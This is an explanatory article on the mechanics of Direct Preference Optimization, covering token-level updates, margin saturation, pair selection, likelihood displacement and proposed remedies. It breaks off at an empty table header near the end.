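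Equal changes in the logits do not produce equal changes in probability. If the logit of "Canberra" rose and that of "Sydney" fell by the same small amount, with no change to the other logits, the log-probability of "Sydney" would fall 2.8 times as much as that of "Canberra" rose. "Melbourne" would also lose some probability, even though its logit did not change, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

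After the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts no longer match, so the updates no longer cancel exactly. Training pushes each later token's logit by the multiplier times one minus the token's probability, upwards in the preferred response and downwards in the dispreferred one. The full stop after "Canberra" has a probability of 0.81 and gets an upward push of about 0.009, while the full stop after "Sydney" has a probability of 0.90 and gets a downward push of about 0.005.

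| Token | Token term | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| The | −0.0105 | 0 |
| capital | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | +0.0182 | +0.047 |
| full stop after Canberra | −0.0105 | +0.009 |
| Sydney | −0.1204 | −0.047 |
| full stop after Sydney | 0 | −0.005 |

A token's term in the reward margin measures how far training has already moved the token's probability from the reference model's. The next update to that token depends on its current probability and its position in the pair. So "The" can have a nonzero term and receive no update, and the last full stop is updated even though its term is zero.

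Neither full stop helps explain why a judge would prefer the first answer. An experiment by Saini and colleagues suggests that punctuation and other very common tokens are similarly uninformative in real data. They cut responses down to these tokens and had a reward model compare the fragments. Its choices matched the human labels on 51.7% of pairs, close to chance, compared with 67.8% for complete responses. Such fragments are unnatural input for a reward model, so the test probably understates what common tokens contribute in context.

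### Why the shared opening can still change

In the example, the probability of "The" fell from 0.80 to 0.72, although training on this pair does not directly change it. Other pairs can cause such a drift. If the preferred answer in a second pair for the same question begins with "Canberra" and the rejected answer begins with "The", the answers differ at the first token, so training on that pair lowers the logit of "The".

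Shared parameters have a similar effect. The network uses the same parameters to predict every token, so a change that makes "Canberra" more likely at one position also alters predictions elsewhere. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses this at the last step of the network, where each logit is the inner product of the hidden state, which the network computes from the text so far, and the vocabulary entry's unembedding, which is the same in every context. Training on a pair changes both vectors, so it also changes the logits in other contexts with similar hidden states.

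The paper derives how fast training on one pair changes the log-probability of any other response to the same prompt. The rate depends on how closely the other response's hidden states align with those of the two responses in the pair, and on a similar comparison between the unembeddings of their first tokens. Additional terms generally raise the other response's probability if it starts with the same tokens as the preferred response, and lower it if it starts like the dispreferred one. The pair weight scales the overall rate, so this indirect change also slows as the margin grows.

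### Gradient dilution in near-identical outputs

The point where two responses first differ matters most when they are otherwise almost identical. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract information from text as JSON, a format that stores records in named fields with brackets, commas and quotation marks. The preferred output is the correct set of records, and the dispreferred output might differ only in labelling one relation "Compare" instead of "Used-for".

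Fodeh and colleagues start from the gradient above and remove the shared opening. They divide the remaining tokens into critical ones, which determine whether a label, a quoted passage or a link between records is correct, and all others, such as brackets and field names. A comma after the first difference follows different text in each output, so the upward push it receives in the correct output and the downward push in the incorrect one need not cancel. Part of DPO's update can therefore go to tokens that do not affect correctness, which Fodeh and colleagues call gradient dilution. On average, critical tokens make up 20.0% of the correct outputs in one of their datasets and 13.4% in the other.

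These shares probably overstate the problem. A bracket the policy predicts with probability 0.999 gets a push on its logit equal to one thousandth of the multiplier. A hundred such brackets together get a tenth of the multiplier, while a label at the first difference gets all of it. Changing one label also leaves the later contexts similar, so many of the opposing pushes should nearly cancel in the shared parameters. The researchers' measurements during training are better evidence than the token counts. With DPO and several of its variants, a visible part of the gradient went to brackets and other uncritical tokens.

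Fodeh and colleagues also point out that DPO does not directly raise the probability of a correct token in the shared opening, even when the model is unsure of it. After the two responses first differ, a correct token can lose probability while the margin grows. They keep the DPO loss and add a second loss, which they call a barrier. At each step, they average the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the preferred response that have a probability below 0.87 under the policy, and add half of this average to the DPO loss. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning restricted to uncertain tokens, including those in the shared opening. The DPO update fades as the margin grows, whereas the barrier keeps training each token until its probability reaches 0.87.

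The barrier adds a stronger push on uncertain tokens and leaves the pushes on brackets and commas in place. It does not identify which uncertain tokens are critical, but in training it was active mostly on critical tokens.

The researchers tested TAB-PO on six Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using messages between patients and clinicians (the PV-Miner dataset) and scientific texts (SciERC). Experts' notes on ambiguous cases supplied 40% of the training pairs. The rest imitated errors the fine-tuned model had made on held-out examples. Compared with the fine-tuned starting models, TAB-PO raised F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, by an average of 3.84 points on PV-Miner and 5.77 on SciERC. It beat the best of six other methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, plain DPO improved relation extraction from scientific texts by 0.51 points,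 while TAB-PO improved it by 6.08.

The gains are large, but they do not establish that dilution limited DPO's performance. The ablations vary the barrier's threshold and weight but always keep the DPO loss, so part of the improvement may come simply from more supervised training on uncertain tokens. The barrier also needs careful tuning. With a threshold of 0.25, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 for the main labels on PV-Miner fell from 80.49 to 61.58, below the 74.80 it reached with plain DPO.

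### Saturation as the margin grows

All margins are zero at the start of a normal run, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that this holds however far apart the two responses are in quality. The weight then falls as the margin grows, which is called saturation. It is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A pair in the wrong order has a weight above 0.5, such as 0.88 at a margin of −2.

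Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate. Without the weight, the push against a dispreferred response never weakens, no matter how improbable the response has become.

All tokens in a pair share the same weight, so changes in the probability of some tokens can shrink the update to the rest. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes each of 300 tokens in a dispreferred response 10% less likely. Their terms add about 3.2 to the margin, and the pair weight falls from 0.5 to 0.04. Every token in the preferred response now gets a multiplier about a twelfth as large as at the start, even if none of them has become more likely.

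A smaller β delays saturation. Suppose training has multiplied the odds between two responses by e⁵⁰. With β at 0.1, the margin is 5 and the multiplier is 0.0007. With β at 0.01, the margin is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.0038, not far below its starting value of 0.005. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) set β to 0.01 when training Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that 3,000 selected pairs gave results comparable to the full dataset, which was 20 times larger. The paper attributes this to updates remaining useful at wider margins.

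### Choosing pairs by their margin

If pairs with wide margins contribute little to the update, developers might save time by leaving them out. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to compute the margin of every pair in a dataset, then train a different model on only the pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that a small margin gives a pair a large weight and marks a case the model is uncertain about.

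In their tests, a Llama 3 model trained with iterative DPO scored the pairs, and the target was the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They kept 10% of each of four datasets, which ranged from 61,000 to 385,000 pairs. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length.

| Dataset | Smallest margins (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
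|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

Training on the selected pairs beat training on a random 10% by about one point on every dataset, and roughly matched or beat training on the full data. On Skywork, scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything. Qi and colleagues trained separate reward models on subsets of SHP and got the best results with 10–15% of the pairs.

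The saturation argument is a weaker explanation of these results than it seems. The margins come from the scoring model, while the target model starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5 on every pair. So a small margin under the scoring model can at most predict that the pair will saturate slowly in the target model. The size of the update also depends on the token gradients, not just the pair weight. Qi and colleagues rank margins by signed value, so the pairs that the scoring model misorders come first. They overlook these pairs when they claim that the weight peaks at a margin of zero, because misordered pairs have weights above 0.5. These pairs may also be mislabelled.

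Deng and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping pairs with large positive margins, because noise in the labels is less likely to have reversed the order of such pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the margin distribution and had GPT-4 judge the results. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Most positive margins | Near zero | Most negative | Random |
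|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 30.75 | 43.00 | 19.75 | 46.50 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 92.25 | 81.25 | 32.00 | 84.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 89.81 | 77.14 | 37.02 | 82.86 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave poor results on all three datasets, even though the model learned those pairs as quickly as the most positive ones. The loss on near-zero pairs stayed higher, so their weights did too, yet training on them produced a worse model than training on random pairs. A large update is therefore not necessarily useful. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different scoring models. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a random sample of the same dataset, so a very negative margin meant that a label contradicted the pattern in the other labels. Qi and colleagues used a scoring model from elsewhere, and its errors may be less informative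 about the labels.

Pairs also train better when a separate reward model gives their two answers clearly different scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and found that pairs with small differences in reward trained poorly. In the best pairs, the preferred answer was usually two standard deviations above the average reward and the rejected answer two below. But the reward difference is not the same as the implicit margin. Deng and colleagues found that the two are only weakly correlated, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives examples in which the implicit margin seems a poor guide to a pair's quality.

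A more plausible rule uses both measures. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) select pairs by how far the model's implicit margin falls short of a target margin based on explicit rewards. This favours pairs with a clear difference in quality that the model has not yet learned. They report better results than with either measure alone across several models and training losses.

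Reward margins leave out much of what makes a preference pair useful. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on coding problems, keeping the preferred answers fixed and changing only which model wrote the wrong ones. Wrong answers from smaller models worked better than those from a model the same size as the one being trained. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching to wrong answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate on new problems from 59.73% to 63.28%. The reward margins recorded during training did not predict which source would work better. The probability of the wrong answers under the reference model was a better predictor, and less probable answers generally gave better results.

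## Why can the margin grow while the preferred response becomes less likely?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the policy gap, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The gap can widen because the preferred response becomes more likely, or because both responses become less likely and the dispreferred one's log-probability falls further. In the Canberra example, the preferred answer's probability fell from 0.308 to 0.299 while the margin grew from 0 to 0.128. Reward accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures only how often training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses may lose probability even when this shift occurs.

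Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss is improving. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, any probability the pair loses overall goes to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, for example paraphrases of it, and harmful if they are much worse. Even a large fall can be hard to notice in long answers. If the log-probability of a 300-token answer drops by 10, the answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but its average token loses only about 3% of its probability.

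### The condition for a fall

Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g⁻ for the gradient of the dispreferred one's. A training step moves the parameters by C · (g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the learning rate times β times the pair weight. For a small step, the change in each log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C · ( |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻ )

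change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|² )

The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Raising one response's probability then also raises the other's. The preferred response becomes less likely when the inner product exceeds the squared length of g⁺. The margin still grows, because its change is the first line minus the second, which equals C · |g⁺ − g⁻|² and is never negative.

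Suppose the squared lengths of g⁺ and g⁻ are 1 and 4, their inner product is 1.5, and C is 1. The preferred response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the dispreferred one's by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so the gap between them grows by 2.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived these conditions and named the effect gradient entanglement. It can also make both responses more likely. If the squared lengths are swapped, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 2.5 and the dispreferred response's by 0.5. When the researchers trained models on Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama 3 8B, while the margin grew in both models. A rise for the dispreferred response is a particular concern in safety training, where that response may be something the model should never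 write.

The inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the preferred response can become less likely only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺. Yuan and colleagues found that it often is. The logit formulas in the previous section suggest two reasons. An unlikely token gets a stronger push than a likely one, so an unlikely response tends to have a long gradient, which tends to grow as the response becomes even less likely. A response with more tokens also tends to have a longer gradient, because it adds more pushes together.

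The condition correctly describes a single small step, but it doesn't explain why the gradients overlap so much. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in simplified models, the gradients' inner product grows as more of the two responses' tokens are similar. Researchers disagree about what else matters.

### A reference model tuned on preferred responses

In the paper that rederived DPO token by token, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preferred responses should be expected to lose probability. Their argument starts from an identity. If responses are sampled from the reference model,

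average implicit reward = −β · KL(ref, π)

This KL divergence is an average over samples from the reference model rather than the policy, so the average implicit reward starts at zero and must become negative as the policy changes.

A response can become more likely even when the average implicit reward is negative. In the two-token tree, the implicit rewards at the optimum are 1.05 for "aa" and −0.95 for each of the other three responses. The reference model gives all four the same probability, so the average is −0.45. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the reference model then reproduces the distribution of those responses, the negative average applies to them, and their average log-probability must fall.

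Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries. When they fine-tuned the model before preference optimisation, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell as the margin grew. Without that stage, the average reward showed little trend and the preferred responses' rewards stayed above zero. They warn that making all the training data less likely in favour of text outside it could cause overfitting.

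The identity is exact, but the conclusion about preferred responses is approximate because a fine-tuned model only approximates the distribution of its training text. The conclusion also applies only to an average over many responses. It does not explain why the preferred response loses more probability in some pairs than in others, or where the lost probability goes.

### Small edits and the squeezing effect

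Another explanation is that the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reported that the preferred responses' log-probability fell during DPO when only a few edits separated the two responses in each pair. This fits the condition above, since responses with mostly the same words should have similar gradients. However, a small edit distance could reflect either a changed comma or a changed fact.

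The squeezing effect explains where the probability goes. When training lowers one token's probability, it raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. The most likely of these therefore rises most, and after the softmax it gains probability while nearly all other tokens lose it.

For example, suppose four tokens could come next. The preferred one has a probability of 0.10, the dispreferred one 0.01, and the other two 0.80 and 0.09. A step of size 1 against the dispreferred token lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the others by 0.10, 0.80 and 0.09, respectively. The most likely token's probability then rises from 0.80 to 0.89, while the preferred token's falls by nearly half, from 0.10 to 0.055.

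*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, credits this analysis to Ren and Sutherland but disputes that it explains displacement. The step in the example leaves out the upward push on the preferred token. With both pushes included, the preferred token's logit rises by 1, the dispreferred token's falls by 1 and the other two stay the same, so the preferred token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability always rises for one-token responses if training cannot change the hidden state behind the logits. Its log-probability then increases at a rate proportional to 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻), which is never negative.

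The proof does not rule out squeezing in longer responses. Once the two responses differ, their later tokens follow different text, so the downward push at one position has no matching upward push there. Squeezing may well contribute to displacement, but it can't be the whole cause.

Later papers differ on whether the "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" are the same thing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the terms as synonyms. It traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where pushing probabilities down makes errors grow quickly, and proposes an optimiser that avoids such regions. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a fall in the probability of both responses from a concentration of probability on the model's most confident outputs. It adds a third pattern, in which text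 that was already improbable loses a disproportionate share of its probability.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also concludes that lost probability goes mainly to the next most likely response. Its proof assumes that this response and the two in the pair together have nearly all the probability. This assumption is plausible for one-word answers, but not for paragraphs, where even the most likely response is usually very improbable.

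### One prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removed most of the suspected causes. Each prompt presented a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it, and the answer was a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so that unstable training could not explain the results. They also repeated the experiment on base models without the fine-tuning stage.

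The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | With fine-tuning first | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
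| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

Displacement therefore does not require long responses, many training pairs or prior fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still affect how much the preferred response's probability falls. In OLMo the falls were far larger with fine-tuning, while in Gemma the "Yes over No" fall was larger without it.

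One of the largest falls in the table, Llama's drop in the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, is also one of the least worrying. Most of the lost probability went to "yes" and to versions of the word with a leading space, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. OLMo's "No over Never" runs were harmful at first, because the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. Developers who stopped training at that point would have had a model that often gave the opposite answer. By step 25, only the spelling had changed, because a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, which left almost nothing for "Yes".

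The proposed cause involves the hidden states and token unembeddings, whose inner products are the logits. Training on a pair moves the hidden state along the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points that way. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated token.

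A one-dimensional example shows how this can reverse an answer. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the unembedding is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so training lowers the hidden state. Lowering it by 0.5 reduces the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1, but raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. In a real network, training also changes the unembeddings, which makes the preferred token more likely. Whether its probability falls overall depends on which effect is stronger.

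### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that similarity between hidden states matters as well. They turn this into a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

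A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The formula has the same form as the condition for a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, but it uses summed hidden states in place of gradients, so computing it takes only one forward pass over the data. The score simplifies the exact expression, which gives every pair of positions its own coefficient, by setting all the coefficients to 1. On average, over 69% of the true coefficients were positive in the models and datasets the researchers checked.

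The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked pairs from two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two final hidden states predicted the falls. Small edits like those in *Smaug* may still cause displacement in datasets built from near-copies, but they are a poor predictor of it in general.

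The CHES score depends partly on response length. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a dispreferred response longer than the preferred one. To avoid filtering by length, the researchers define a normalised version, which divides each sum of hidden states by the number of tokens in its response.

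### When refusal training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement does harm in a more realistic setting, safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse improper requests, and had each model write two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

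DPO on these pairs reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpful answers, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. Training made the dispreferred refusal less likely, but this also made the preferred refusal less likely, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

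Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone also reduced refusals. Filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores increased refusals instead. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also increased refusals, but by less than filtering did.

The comparison is not quite even, because the filtered runs made about one update and the full-data runs made about a dozen. SORRY-Bench supplied about 370 training prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. Fewer updates could explain why the model did not get worse, but not why refusals rose. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but the decline returned when more were kept. A second dataset, with human-labelled answers from many models and one refusal per pair, caused no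 displacement, although the researchers trained on it with a learning rate one fifth as large.

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign when many different answers would be acceptable, since DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions. They see mathematics as the opposite case, because few responses are correct and nearly any probability that a correct solution loses goes to wrong ones. The source of the preferred response also matters. Yuan and colleagues argue that its probability should not fall if a stronger model or a human expert wrote it, but that the ideal is less clear if both responses came from a model still in training.

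### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to reward the preferred response's own probability. DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the loss becomes

−log σ( m − λ · max(0, log (ref(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁺ | x)) ) )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, the update gives g⁺ a weight of β + λ and g⁻ a weight of β, both multiplied by the logistic factor. If λ equals β, the preferred response gets twice the weight of the dispreferred one. In the numerical example above, its log-probability then changes by 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 instead of −0.5.

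Other methods add a supervised fine-tuning term that is always active, while TAB-PO restricts such a term to uncertain tokens. An always-active term does not shrink with the pair weight, so the balance shifts steadily towards the preferred response as the pair weight falls. With β at 0.1 and a pair weight of 0.5, a supervised term with weight 0.05 gives the preferred response twice the weight of the dispreferred one. When the pair weight has fallen to 0.05, the preferred response has 11 times the weight.

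Too much weight on the preferred response also causes problems. The table varies only the weight on g⁺, keeping the example's gradients and the weight on g⁻ fixed.

| Weight on g⁺ relative to g⁻ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 6 | +4.5 | +5.0 | −0.5 |

At a ratio of 3, the dispreferred response also becomes more likely. At a ratio of 6, the dispreferred response gains more than the preferred one, so the gap shrinks.

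### The disentanglement band

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out which ratios are safe. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and is positive, as it typically is in fine-tuning, a small step preserves the preferred response and suppresses the dispreferred one when

ρ · |g⁻| / |g⁺| ≤ weight on g⁺ / weight on g⁻ ≤ (1/ρ) · |g⁻| / |g⁺|

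They call this range the disentanglement band. In the example, ρ is 0.75 and g⁻ is twice as long as g⁺, so the band runs from 1.5 to 2.67. DPO always uses a ratio of 1, which is too low here. The band narrows as the gradients' directions become more similar and shrinks to a single point when they are the same. So it may be very hard to find a weighting that works for nearly identical responses, which is a reason to choose better pairs as well as change the loss.

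The band also helps explain how other losses behave. CPO drops the reference model and adds a constant push on the preferred response. In Chen and colleagues' runs, it often reached or crossed the band's upper edge, and both responses became more likely. DIL-BCE, which scores the two responses separately, stayed well inside the band. Its weight on the dispreferred response is the logistic function of that response's log-ratio to the reference model, so the downward push fades as the response becomes less likely, regardless of how the preferred response's likelihood changes.

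The researchers propose reward calibration, which adjusts the two weights during training so that their ratio tracks |g⁻| / |g⁺|. This value is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, and equals 2 in the example. The method estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer and smooths them over time, which increased the training time of a Mistral 7B run from about 11 hours to 11.4. Across several losses and model sizes, calibration more often kept the preferred response from becoming less likely.

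Calibration's effect on benchmark scores is harder to judge. For Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, and the average for another loss, DDRO, from 16.53 to 36.34. But the uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models had identical scores on three of the six, including 22.70% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25%. The same DPO model scored normally on school mathematics. This points to a fault in those runs or their evaluation rather than ordinary displacement. With calibration, the average for five other losses on Mistral 7B changed by between −0.05 and +0.39 points, and DPO on Qwen2.5 7B gained 0.48. Calibration seems useful as protection against failed runs, but there is little reason in these results to expect it to improve a model when training already works.

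### SLIME and other recent remedies

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) replaces the DPO loss with three terms and uses no reference model. The first is a constant reward for the preferred response's log-probability. The second penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the dispreferred response, since a rejected answer usually contains plenty of correct grammar and sound partial reasoning. It rises steeply once a token's probability falls below about 0.29. The third widens the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token but, unlike the DPO loss, switches off completely when the gap reaches 1.5.

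They fine-tuned three base models on a third of UltraFeedback, then applied each method to the rest. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10, and Arena-Hard gives a percentage win rate against a baseline model.

| Model | Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
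| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score on every model, but on Arena-Hard its lead over DPO was within the margin of error for Qwen and Gemma, and DPO did better on Llama. Removing the reward for the preferred response reduced performance the most, lowering Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21. Without the penalty on improbable tokens, it was 5.74.

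Afanasyev and Iov read SimPO's poor results as evidence that models "unlearn" good responses when a loss rewards only the margin. They report no likelihoods for the preferred responses, so the results do not establish that displacement caused SimPO's failures or that preventing it produced SLIME's gains. SLIME's reward for the preferred response also acts as supervised fine-tuning on new data, so fine-tuning a model on the same preferred responses alone would show how much of SLIME's improvement comes from that effect.

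Other proposals do not change the weights on the two responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived with other measures of distance from the reference model, and looks for those that prevent displacement and keep the loss tractable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches for small parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, rather than judging a change by the gap alone.

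## What do the reference model and response length contribute to the margin?

Grouped by model rather than by response, the log-probabilities in the margin give

m = β · (policy gap − reference gap)

where each gap is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. In the Canberra example, the policy gap is 1.50 and the reference gap is 0.22.

The reference gap is fixed during training, so the margin measures how far the policy gap has moved from a starting value that differs from pair to pair. The policy gap alone determines which of the two responses the model is more likely to write.

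### Positive margins and wrong rankings

Suppose the reference model gives the dispreferred response 148 times the probability of the preferred one, a reference gap of −5. Training reduces this to 7.4 times, a policy gap of −2. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 · (−2 + 5) = 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. The pair counts as correct in the training log because the margin is positive, even though the policy still gives the dispreferred response a much higher probability.

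Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gap exceeds the reference gap, while policy ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gap exceeds zero. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured policy ranking accuracy in published models. On AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, four preference-tuned models, including the DPO versions of Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, gave the preferred response the higher probability only 40–42% of the time. This is partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Comparing average log-probabilities per token raised the figures to 53–54%, still close to chance.

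The optimum of the DPO loss would do much better. If a share s of raters prefers y⁺, then at the optimum

policy gap = reference gap + (1/β) · log( s / (1 − s) )

If three quarters of raters favour the preferred response and β is 0.1, the second term is 11. A pair with a reference gap of −15 would therefore stay in the wrong order even after perfect training, but few pairs have a gap that negative. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would have given the four models median accuracies of 93–99% across a range of β values.

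Real training stops far short of this optimum. If the reference gap is −c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin reaches βc, which means a loss of at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, a reference gap of −5 requires a loss below 0.474, and a gap of −50 requires one below 0.007. Gaps of −50 need not be rare, because if tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with that gap from length alone. Such a pair needs a margin of 5 to be ranked correctly, but long before then its pair weight is so small that it hardly affects training.

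Experiments that trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues confirmed this. In a Pythia run, at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

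A model with higher ranking accuracy is not always better, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose together while the model's weights stayed close to their starting values. As the weights moved further from those values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. This happened both during a DPO run and when they multiplied the reference gap in the loss by factors from 0 to 2.

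### A smaller β moves the policy further

A margin of 1 requires the policy gap to move by 10 at β = 0.1 and by 200 at β = 0.005. The larger move can overturn many more of the reference model's rankings. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B on UltraFeedback with five values of β in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. The table gives reward accuracy and policy ranking accuracy on the validation set, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score.

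| β | Mistral: reward | Mistral: policy | Mistral: score | Tülu: reward | Tülu: policy | Tülu: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
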